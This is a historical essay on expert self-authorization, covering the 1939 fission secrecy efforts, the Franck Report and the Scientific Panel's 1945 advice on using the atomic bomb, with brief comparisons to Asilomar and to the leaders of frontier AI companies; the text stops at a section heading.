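# Scientists Deciding for Humanity: The 1945 Atomic Bomb Petitions, the 1975 Asilomar Conference and the Leaders of AI Companies

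## What it means for experts to act for everyone

Sometimes a few specialists learn of a danger before governments or the public do. In 1939, physicists saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and so make a bomb. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA (DNA that joins pieces from different organisms), and some of them feared that the experiments might make a harmless microbe dangerous. The people who build the most capable AI systems are arguably in the same position now. The cases differ in most other ways, but they all raise the question of what a few people may do about a danger that others don't know about.

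### Four things experts can do

- They can decide the matter themselves. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot did this in April 1939, when he published measurements on uranium that colleagues in New York had asked him to withhold.
- They can advise the people who decide. Albert Einstein did this in August 1939, when he wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb.
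- They can protest to those people. The physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues did this in July 1945, when they signed a petition to President Harry Truman about the use of the bomb on Japan.
- They can halt their own work. A committee of American molecular biologists did this in July 1974, when its members put off certain recombinant DNA experiments and asked scientists everywhere to do the same.

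Experts who make a decision themselves take it away from whoever had it, which advice and protest do not do. Halting one's own work is harder to classify. Scientists may stop their own experiments without asking permission, and one who stops changes little. But if a whole field stops together, the public loses the research and avoids its risks, much as if a government had banned it.

### Mandate, legitimacy and knowing more

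A mandate is authority to decide, granted by the people affected or by an institution that answers to them. A legislator gets one from voters, and a safety regulator gets one from the legislature. Self-authorization means acting without a mandate on a matter that affects everyone, on the basis of one's own knowledge or position. The term does not imply that the act is wrong.

A disclaimer of authority is a statement by experts or company leaders that they have no right, or no special competence, to settle a question. A person can have one without the other. Szilard's memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, has an early example. In 1939 the physicist Eugene Wigner told his colleagues that uranium was too serious a business for them to handle alone and that they had to inform the government, though he had no doubts about their physics.

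Legitimacy is the quality that makes a decision deserve acceptance, even from people who disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats it as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions people make within them, and describes authority as "a right to rule". The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* extends the idea beyond states to the standing of any ruling organization, such as an international agency or a town, to exercise its power. One can study legitimacy empirically, by asking whether people accept a decision, or normatively, by asking whether it deserves acceptance. The answers can differ, and the definition used here is the normative one.

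Expertise does not by itself entitle someone to decide for others. A surgeon knows far better than the patient what an operation is likely to do, but still needs the patient's consent, because the body and the risk are the patient's. The physicists of 1939 faced the same gap between knowing and being entitled to choose. Szilard wanted to keep any work on a chain reaction secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this absurd because he considered a chain reaction a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

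The people in that conversation disagreed about what a ten per cent chance of a bomb called for, and whether it justified breaking with the custom of open publication, though nobody disputed the number. Physicists could estimate the risk, but how much of it to run, and what to give up to avoid it, depended on how one weighed the outcomes. Physicists had no better standing to weigh them than anyone else a bomb might kill. Knowledge may well bring duties, such as a duty to warn, but whether an emergency can ever substitute for a mandate is disputed.

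### The physicists who prompted the bomb project

In the early history of the atomic bomb, it was mostly scientists who pressed governments to act. Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany in 1933 to escape the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions ever since. In such a reaction, a neutron strikes a nucleus, the nucleus releases two more, those two can strike others, and the energy multiplies. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that Szilard was already proposing in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share risky results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they found scientific secrecy alien and suspected that he had taken out his patents for money.

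Leo Szilard learned of uranium fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in January 1939. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot in Paris to suggest that, if fission released neutrons, nobody should publish it. He then borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia. Fermi's group found them too. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then had to decide whether to let them be published.

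Szilard, Fermi and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, met in Washington to discuss whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but he gave way, saying that "after all this is a democracy" and he would abide by the majority of the three. Within days they learned that Joliot's team had already reported the neutrons in *Nature*, and Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended, was still unpublished. They referred the dispute to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

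While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to organize the rest of the field. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery and protect the credit for it, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, but Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, attributed the refusal to one paper that had been published before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who could read the participants' letters and cables, found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also expected others to break the pact, needed priority to win funds for work on nuclear power, and thought a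 bomb was many years away. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees without secure positions at Columbia.

Pegram then let the American papers go ahead, so one laboratory's choice to publish had decided the matter for the others. The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5) appeared on 22 April. Weart traces the start of official uranium research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to its publication.

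Szilard next worried about the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo. In July he and Wigner drove out to Long Island to find Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family. They first planned for Einstein to write to a Belgian cabinet member, but to give the State Department a copy and two weeks to answer before sending the letter. They would have taken silence as permission, which Szilard later offered as proof of how inexperienced they were. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, told them to go to the President instead, and Szilard drafted the text that Einstein signed on 2 August.

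In the letter, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* reprints in full, Einstein calls it his duty to bring the facts to Roosevelt's attention. He describes a chain reaction in uranium as almost certain in the near future and a bomb as conceivable, "though much less certain", adding that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. His requests are modest. He suggests that the President name someone he trusts to keep in touch with the physicists, watch the supply of ore, and help find money for experiments, from private donors if need be. He does not ask the government to build the weapon.

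Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October 1939, after the outbreak of war had delayed it. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee, which met ten days later. According to Szilard, the physicists had hoped for the government's blessing so that they could approach foundations, and money came up almost by accident. The letter led to the Manhattan Project less directly than popular histories often suggest. Its first result was $6,000, and the full industrial effort began only on the eve of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Smyth gives much of the credit for that later step to reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and to encouraging results from Britain.

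Meanwhile, secrecy returned in another way. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper concluding that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing it, and Einstein let the White House know that it would appear unless someone held it up. Szilard was partly restraining himself and partly putting pressure on the government. When he raised censorship with the Uranium Committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

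Around June 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He worked through a committee of the National Research Council, and his group decided which papers to hold back. Weart slightly overstates when he describes this as the work of physicists alone, without government involvement, since Smyth lists among the members Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the Uranium Committee. But no law required authors to comply, and they did. One of the results the physicists withheld, at Pegram's request, was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite usable in a reactor. German physicists measured carbon wrongly later that year and turned to scarce heavy water instead. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of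 the war. Nobody can test that, but the episode is the best evidence that the physicists' self-censorship mattered.

### Three institutional settings

The physicists soon lost control of the uranium work they had started. In June 1940 Szilard and Fermi attended a meeting of technical advisers on uranium, which Briggs opened by announcing that the group would dissolve at the end of the day. He explained that if the work failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look awkward to have spent public money on the advice of men who were not long-standing citizens. That summer a new federal defence research body took over the uranium work. It required security clearances and compartmentalized the research, so that people received only the information they needed for their own task. In early 1942 its leaders chose to hand the programme to the Army, and the National Counterintelligence Center's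 *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives the Army's ability to keep secrets as an important reason. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August and, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge on 17 September.

Six men set general policy for the atomic bomb project: the President, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They had a mandate of a kind through an elected president, but the public did not know the project existed. Scientists lower down could send opinions up the chain but could not share them outside the project. One of these scientists was Szilard, chief physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), the project's Chicago laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*,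 some of the scientists believed by 1945 that having built the bomb gave them a right to help determine its use.

Molecular biology in the early 1970s had almost none of this secrecy. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a field that grew after the war on public money, chiefly from the US National Institutes of Health, which he directed from 1975. Panels of fellow scientists judged who should receive grants. Researchers in a dozen countries shared results, methods and enzymes at frequent meetings, because credit went to whoever reported a finding first. Fredrickson calls the network "largely self-regulating" and treats its members' belief in their right to regulate themselves as the central theme of the controversy that followed. The biologists could therefore stop an experiment, or discuss its dangers in a journal, without military permission. They also depended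 on the goodwill of taxpayers, who mostly could not follow the work but expected better health from it.

Private companies build most advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which industry alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. The count relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand, so it shows the general pattern but is not complete. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. The report finds that the most capable models are the least transparent, and that firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of some of their systems. They withhold this information for commercial reasons. Investors and customers fund frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable models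 of their time, and owners and boards choose the companies' leaders. Like the biologists and unlike the Manhattan Project physicists, these leaders can halt a project on their own authority, but their rivals may carry on.

### The cases in order

- February–April 1939: Szilard and his friends ask physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold fission results, and Joliot declines.
- August 1939: Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt.
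- June 1940: American physicists begin to censor their own papers on fission.
- June 1945: A Met Lab committee under the chemist and physicist James Franck urges a demonstration of the bomb before any use against Japan.
- June 1945: The Scientific Panel, four physicists who advise the government's Interim Committee on atomic energy, concludes that no demonstration would bring surrender.
- July 1945: Szilard circulates his petition to Truman.
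- July 1945: The first bomb test goes ahead, after project physicists have calculated that it will not set the atmosphere alight.
- July 1974: A committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg calls for a moratorium, an agreed halt, on some recombinant DNA experiments.
- February 1975: About 150 scientists meet at Asilomar, on the California coast, to settle how the work may resume.
- 1976–1977: The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, holds hearings on recombinant DNA research and hands the question to a citizens' review board.
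- 2020s: Leaders of frontier AI companies speak about their own authority, some of their workers sign open letters, and some companies pause parts of their work.

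## The Franck Report against using the bomb on Japan, June 1945

### Who wrote it and where it went

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which left Japan as the only likely target for the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, eight men under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The next day Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Met Lab and sat on the committee's Scientific Panel, briefed his staff in Chicago on the committee's conclusions. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a flurry of activity after the briefing, and by 11 June seven of the staff had finished a sixteen-page reply.

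James Franck chaired the committee. He was a refugee from Germany and Nobel laureate in physics who helped run the laboratory's chemistry division. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. They titled their report as one on political and social problems, but historians call it *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Rabinowitch drafted it, but he later wrote that Franck and Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on whether to use the bomb on Japan.

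Met Lab scientists had been writing about the atom's future for most of a year. In November 1944 a committee under Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, sent Compton a prospectus on postwar atomic research, a field it named "nucleonics". *Nucleonics* (Eilbert, 2025) quotes a memorandum from that effort by the theoretical physicist Lothar Nordheim, who expected political and commercial pressure after the war. "The only group with real information and no direct bias will be scientists," Nordheim wrote. Historians have tended to attribute the Franck Report to its authors' consciences. Eilbert thinks the University of Chicago's archive encourages this because it mixes Franck's personal and professional papers. He may have a point, since the seven authors present their advice as part of planning for the "postwar organization of nucleonics".

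Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. Compton added a covering note objecting that Franck and his colleagues had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and had overlooked that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. He still urged Stimson to study the report, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

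Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. His assistant George Harrison sent him a summary on 26 June, but by then the Interim Committee had followed the Scientific Panel's advice and reaffirmed its recommendation. The Carnegie Endowment considers it unclear how much the administration discussed the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write to Washington or go there and never get a reaction.

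### What the authors claimed for themselves

The Franck Report begins by saying that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". It then explains that events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" to their own country and all others that the rest of mankind did not know about. They therefore felt it their duty to urge the government to study the political problems and prepare the necessary decisions.

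The Franck Report describes the scientists as citizens, which matters because a citizen needs no special competence to raise an alarm. Ordinarily many citizens could have raised this one, but secrecy had limited the number to those who worked on the project. The duty the report describes therefore came from how few people knew, and it was a duty to inform the government, which is far short of a right to decide the matter.

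A few lines later they give a slightly different basis for their obligation to offer solutions: their knowledge of the science and their "prolonged preoccupation with its world-wide political implications". This partly conflicts with the disclaimer, because years of thinking about the politics of the bomb gave them some competence in policy, and in the pages that follow they judge Soviet intentions, American opinion and the chances of a treaty. Still, they make these judgments as advisers. They kept the report secret, addressed it to a body that Stimson had created for such questions, and repeatedly asked the country's highest leaders to weigh the considerations.

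The Franck Report also addresses an obvious objection, that scientists had started the project and could hardly complain when the Army wanted to use the result. It answers that they had pushed for the bomb because they feared Germany would build one and use it without scruple. The report implies that this reason no longer applied once Germany was out of the war.

### Why a monopoly could not last

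The Franck Report considers two ways the United States might hope to be safe without an international agreement. The country could keep its discoveries secret or build bombs so fast that nobody would dare to attack.

The Franck Report argues that secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything except some engineering processes, and the French could catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the implications by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. After the war, the project's own scientists would move to universities and continue closely related work.

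The Franck Report argued that controlling the ore would fail too. Western powers held the largest known uranium deposits, but the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside their sphere, and the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land. The report considered it foolish to stake American security on there being no large deposits in Soviet territory. This contradicted the Army's view. General Groves, the project's head, considered control of ore even more important to an American monopoly than secrecy, according to Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report* (2012).

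The Franck Report argues that a larger stockpile does not protect a country against a surprise attack, even though American industry could certainly produce more and better bombs than any other country's. A larger stockpile may even invite an attack, because an enemy who expects to lose a long contest has a reason to strike first. Such an enemy could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and set them all off together. The United States would have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were spread over a huge area.

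The Franck Report estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton might destroy over ten square miles of a city, and that a nation with ten tons of atomic explosive could wipe out 500 square miles or more. Destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would be enough to cripple the United States. Without an international agreement, the only protection the scientists could think of was to break up the big cities and scatter industry until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. They admitted that the difficulties were staggering and asked for experts to begin studying the idea at once.

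This part of the argument has held up worst. The United States never dispersed its cities, and in eight decades no nuclear power has launched the surprise attack that the Franck Report warned of. Defenders of nuclear deterrence credit the threat of retaliation, which the committee thought would be badly weakened. But the committee was thinking of bombers and did not foresee missiles hidden in submarines, which a first strike cannot easily destroy.

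### Why the first use mattered

The Franck Report argued that neither secrecy nor a larger stock of bombs could protect the United States, which left only an international agreement. It expected every power to want one. Britain and France were hopelessly exposed, and even the Soviet Union, which had the space to disperse its industry and a government able to order it, would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. The report concluded that only a lack of trust stood in the way, so how America first revealed the bomb was "of great, perhaps fateful importance".

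One option was to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. Franck's committee doubted that this would end the war, because the first bombs would be small and inefficient and ordinary bombing would already have burned most of the major cities. The committee conceded that an attack would bring some military gains, perhaps important ones, but thought that the horror and loss of confidence it caused in the Soviet Union, allied countries and neutral countries might outweigh those gains and even the American lives saved. A nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it very hard to persuade others that it sincerely wanted to abolish such weapons.

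The Franck Report proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime alliance was then called. America could then tell the world that it had the weapon but had chosen not to use it, and would renounce it if other nations joined in supervising it. The report acknowledged that this "may sound fantastic".

The demonstration proposed in the Franck Report was mainly for the allies and neutral countries. Only afterward might Japan receive an ultimatum. Most later arguments about the proposal, starting with the Scientific Panel's, have been about whether a demonstration would have made Japan surrender, which the Franck Report barely discusses. Its signers cared most about relations between the United States and the Soviet Union after the war. The historian Martin Sherwin, cited by the National Security Archive,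 has pointed out that the signers and President Truman's circle both assumed an atomic attack on Japan would shock the Soviets, but drew opposite conclusions from this.

An agreement would also need enforcement, since no country could "stake its whole existence" on other nations' signatures. The authors sketched two systems:

- The simpler one would ration uranium ore, so that no country got enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. This would also rule out nuclear power.
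- The other would allow unlimited production but track every pound of uranium from the mine onward, which would take more trust. Producers might also dilute the bomb material with other isotopes, so that a government that broke the agreement would need two or three years to purify it.

They offered both as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and international lawyers to study.

### The argument if no agreement is possible

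This argument depends on hope for a treaty, which many people in 1945 did not have. For them, the Franck Report made a second argument, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". It argued that if a nuclear arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to begin as late as possible.

The Franck Report argued that the United States would benefit from delaying an arms race until it had a substantial stockpile of bomb material. The first stage of production, based largely on separating the rare isotope uranium-235, had taken about three years and enormous plants. The second stage, which would convert common isotopes of uranium and thorium into fissionable material, was only just beginning, and the report estimated that it would take five or six years to yield such a stockpile. Until then, every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. Dropping a bomb on Japan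 would show every government that the weapon worked. If the United States kept quiet, other countries would enter the race reluctantly and on guesswork.

This reasoning counts just as heavily against a public demonstration, as the Franck Report says in its summary. The report could therefore oppose an unannounced attack on Japan whether or not international control was achievable, which gives it much of its force. But what it recommends instead depends entirely on which was true. The United States should demonstrate the bomb publicly if control was achievable and keep it secret otherwise. Choosing between the two meant estimating the chances of an agreement with Stalin. The scientists had disclaimed authority on that sort of question, and they left it to the government.

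They also recognized weaknesses in the case for delay. The public might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen. News might leak and start the arms race anyway, and other nations might resent a program carried on in secret. They did not know that Soviet intelligence already had sources inside the Manhattan Project, which further weakened the case.

### Standing in for an absent public

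The bomb was secret, so pollsters could not ask Americans whether to use it. The Franck Report instead cited recent polls on poison gas, which the United States held in large stocks but did not use. The polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war in the Far East. The report argued from this that Americans, if they understood what atomic bombs did, might not support being the first to use them on civilians either.

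The Franck Report at first says only that public support for using the bomb was "not at all certain". Later, answering the claim that taxpayers would demand a return on the money spent, it is much bolder, saying one could "be certain" that Americans who learned what the weapon could do would support all attempts to make its use impossible. The polls do not justify that certainty. The report had conceded that people's special revulsion at gas was partly irrational, since gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets, and an irrational revulsion at one weapon is poor evidence about another. When Gallup asked Americans in August 1945, 85 percent approved of the bombings. Those respondents had just seen the war end, so they were answering a rather different question from the one the report considered, but the result still counts against the confident version of the claim.

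The Franck Report's more lasting idea was a procedure for approving the bomb's use. After a demonstration, the United States could use the bomb on Japan if it obtained the approval of the United Nations and of public opinion at home, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate a target area. Other nations could then "assume a share of the responsibility". This approval would have supplied a mandate that neither the scientists nor, on this question, the government had. The report did not explain how the United States would seek approval from its allies and its public in the middle of a war, or what would count as approval.

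Many later accounts leave out these conditions. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, objects to the common view that the report totally opposed using the bomb. He blames Compton, whose covering note said the authors wanted an international ban on using the weapon in war but did not mention the conditions under which they would accept an attack. Harrison told Stimson that they opposed use "against any enemy country at this time". Kirstein calls this inaccurate too, which seems harsh, because the authors did oppose an early, unannounced attack. But he is right that they would have accepted a later one under their conditions.

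Kirstein also describes their arguments as tactical rather than ethical, which is mostly fair. They weigh the loss of trust and of the American lead, and hardly discuss the people of the target city, though they write with distaste of the "wholesale destruction of civilian life". They may have been choosing arguments that would persuade a Secretary of War. Szilard thought the moral case had to be made separately, and he began his petition three weeks later.

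### The forecasts and the Soviet test

The Franck Report predicted that without an international agreement, the nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to match the United States if it kept working hard.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and about three weeks after Hiroshima, so the shorter forecast was very nearly right, partly by luck. The Franck Report assumed that Soviet scientists would work from general physics and their own research, but spies had given them the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Without that help the test would probably have come later, though perhaps not by much.

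How accurate the longer forecast was depends on what "draw even" means. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, so they were close behind in technology by the dates given in the Franck Report. They remained far behind in number of weapons throughout the 1950s. The Franck Report also said that other countries might have the bomb within ten years, and by 1955 Britain had one as well.

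Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, notes that Washington ignored the Franck Report's advice and that an arms race followed. The race does not prove the report's whole argument, because the Franck committee expected one after any revelation of the bomb unless an agreement came with it. The committee's distinctive claim was that surprise use would make such an agreement much less likely. Later events cannot show whether this was right, because Stalin might have refused international inspection even after a demonstration of the bomb.

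### Censorship and publication

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. Chicago's atomic scientists were campaigning for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control, and the officer who forwarded the request thought they wanted to show that scientists had discussed these problems before the bombs fell. The Army agreed to declassify the report but in February ordered eight changes. The altered text appeared on 1 May 1946 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Rabinowitch had helped found.

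Some of the Army's changes had a technical purpose. It removed references to thorium, which Groves had been trying to buy up in secret. The Franck Report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb, and the Army changed "million" to "thousand". Wellerstein thinks this was probably because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes protected no secret that he can identify. The censors cut the sentence on the "fateful importance" of how America revealed the weapon, another warning that surprise use might destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy rather than military expediency. They also softened a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" into a phrase about considerations of military tactics.

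Someone had covered another sentence so thoroughly with ink and typed x's that Wellerstein could read it only when he found an original copy in the National Archives in 2014. It expressed the fear that early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is unsure only of the word "nascent".

The edited text, which circulates as *The "Franck Report"* (1945), also lacks two things that were not on the Army's list, the doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will and the account of the second stage of production. Wellerstein could not establish who rewrote the latter passage. Readers in 1946 got a weaker argument on both assumptions, because the edits removed the plainest statement of the case about trust and the timetable from the case for delay. Kutchesfahani calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control, and dates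 that standing from the 1946 publication.

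## The Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb, June 1945

On 16 June, four days after Franck left his committee's unsolicited report in Washington, four physicists whom the government had asked for advice recommended using the bomb, contrary to the report. This Scientific Panel consisted of Arthur Compton of the Met Lab; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who led one of the efforts to separate uranium-235; and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. They ended their two-page paper by saying they had no special competence in the matter.

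### How the question of use reached the Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945, with Truman's approval, to serve until a permanent body took over atomic energy. Its members included the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who were already helping to set the project's policy, and Karl Compton, a physicist who was president of MIT and Arthur Compton's brother. The others were officials: Stimson, his assistant George Harrison, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and became Secretary of State in July.

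Accounts differ on what Stimson asked the committee to do. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), its official task covered wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, with no mention of using the bomb. *The Interim Committee Report*, a chapter of the Department of Energy's history of the project, lists the proper wartime use of atomic weapons among its duties. General Groves later claimed that the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves tended to justify himself after the fact, so his claim is not conclusive. Planning for an attack was certainly ahead of any discussion of whether to make one. By 10 May a separate Target Committee, which Groves had set up that spring, had given him a list of Japanese cities with Kyoto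 and Hiroshima at the top.

On 31 May the Interim Committee and its Panel discussed secrecy, relations with the Soviet Union, the bomb's likely effect on Japan and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Over lunch the group discussed Lawrence's suggestion that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. By the end of the day the members had agreed that the best target was a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein, cited in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the target was neither purely military nor purely civilian.

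On 1 June the committee met executives from four of the project's industrial contractors, who strengthened its belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production. On 6 June, ten days before the Panel finished its paper, Stimson gave Truman the committee's advice to use the bomb promptly and without warning.

### The two pages of 16 June

In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that the first use of the weapon should promote good international relations. They also accepted an "obligation to our nation" to use it so that fewer Americans would die fighting Japan. By calling use an obligation, they partly answered the question before discussing it.

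The panel first recommends that, before any attack, the United States tell Britain, Russia, France and China that its work on atomic weapons has made considerable progress and that the weapons may be ready during the war, and ask how the countries could cooperate. Britain was already a partner in the project, but telling Moscow would have been a change of policy. Stimson had told Truman on 6 June that the committee wanted the bomb kept secret until after the first attack, and the two men had agreed that Truman would stall if the Soviets asked about it.

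The paper then reports that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration. They hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them immediately would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stressed the American lives that immediate use could save. They also thought it would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel sided mostly with the second group. Its members could not think of a technical demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

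The Panel summarized the disagreement fairly but gave little argument for its own view. It didn't explain why using the bomb would improve international relations. Compton's covering note to the Franck Report had at least offered a reason, that military use would warn the world about future wars. The Panel also judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, whereas Franck's committee had proposed one mainly to win the trust of other nations.

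The choice between a demonstration and direct use also left out other options. The museum lists six that planners had considered that spring, including an attack on a city after a warning. Officials were also debating whether to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Tokyo, had urged Truman to do so in a memorandum on 13 June. The Panel mentioned neither a warning nor the emperor. Its members may well have known nothing of Grew's memorandum, which is a reason to doubt that four physicists could tell whether an acceptable alternative existed.

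The Panel ended by writing that scientists had "no proprietary rights" regarding "these general aspects of the use of atomic energy". Its members said they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the problems, but had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power would bring.

### What the disclaimer does

The Panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights," meaning that making the bomb did not entitle them to decide what happened to it. Some of their colleagues in the project thought that making it gave them at least a right to help decide, so the phrase may have been partly a reply to the scientists in Chicago. The Panel also denied that its members had any special competence, which would have been a separate reason to listen to them.

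Whether a demonstration would make a government surrender is a political and military question, and so is whether the alternatives are acceptable. The disclaimer's reasoning therefore applies to the advice on Japan, even though its wording can be read as covering only the "general aspects" of atomic energy. The paper gives its conclusion without any technical findings. The physicists could have estimated the chance that the bomb would fail, how far away people could see the explosion, or how soon the next bomb would be ready, all of which bear on whether a demonstration was practical.

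Read charitably, the Panel was being candid. The government had asked for its members' view, and refusing to answer would have withheld the opinion of some of the few people who had thought about the question. They answered, reported that others disagreed, and said how far their judgment should be trusted. They were not authorizing themselves, because they left the decision to officials who answered to the President. Critics of the Panel should hold Franck's committee to the same standard, since it disclaimed authority at the start and then gave sixteen pages of political judgment.

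But the disclaimer doesn't qualify the advice. A cautious adviser might have written that the Panel saw no alternative but that people who knew Japan might. The Panel stated its conclusion flatly and left readers to discount it themselves. Once discounted, the conclusion carries little weight, because "We see no acceptable alternative" is useful evidence only when the people looking are competent to find one.

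The disclaimer also weakened Franck's side of the argument more than the panel's. If scientists have no special competence in politics, then Franck's committee had none either, and officials could set aside both papers and continue preparing to bomb a city. The disclaimer therefore helped the existing plan, whatever the four men intended. Oppenheimer used a similar argument in July to discourage a petition at Los Alamos.

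Critics can also complain that the Panel had influence without having to answer for it. Its members wrote in secret, and the colleagues whose views they summarized could not correct the summary. According to the Department of Energy, the Panel was supposed to connect the project's scientists with policymakers. The government allowed its members to tell their staff that the Panel had complete freedom to present its views. The museum adds that one reason for creating the Panel was to calm scientists uneasy about using the bomb. It cites the Franck Report and the Szilard petition as examples of this unease, although both came after Stimson had appointed the Panel. The four members had led major parts of the project, and nobody had chosen them to represent the people who worked under them.

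The charitable reading seems right about the Panel's motives, and the critical reading seems right about the effect of its paper. Even if an adviser honestly states their limits, their advice isn't safe to rely on when it gives a confident conclusion outside those limits.

### Whether the Panel had read the Franck Report

Compton had certainly read the Franck Report, because he wrote its covering note. The evidence that the Panel's other three members had read it is weaker. The Panel never names the report or the scientists who wrote it. It repeats one of the report's main arguments, that using the bomb would harm later negotiations, but Compton could have passed that on in conversation. The Department of Energy's account says that the Panel disagreed with the report, and Burr says more carefully that it "tacitly disagreed". The Panel knew the Chicago position in outline but did not answer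 the report's case in detail. In particular, it ignored the argument that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay revealing the bomb.

### How much the advice mattered

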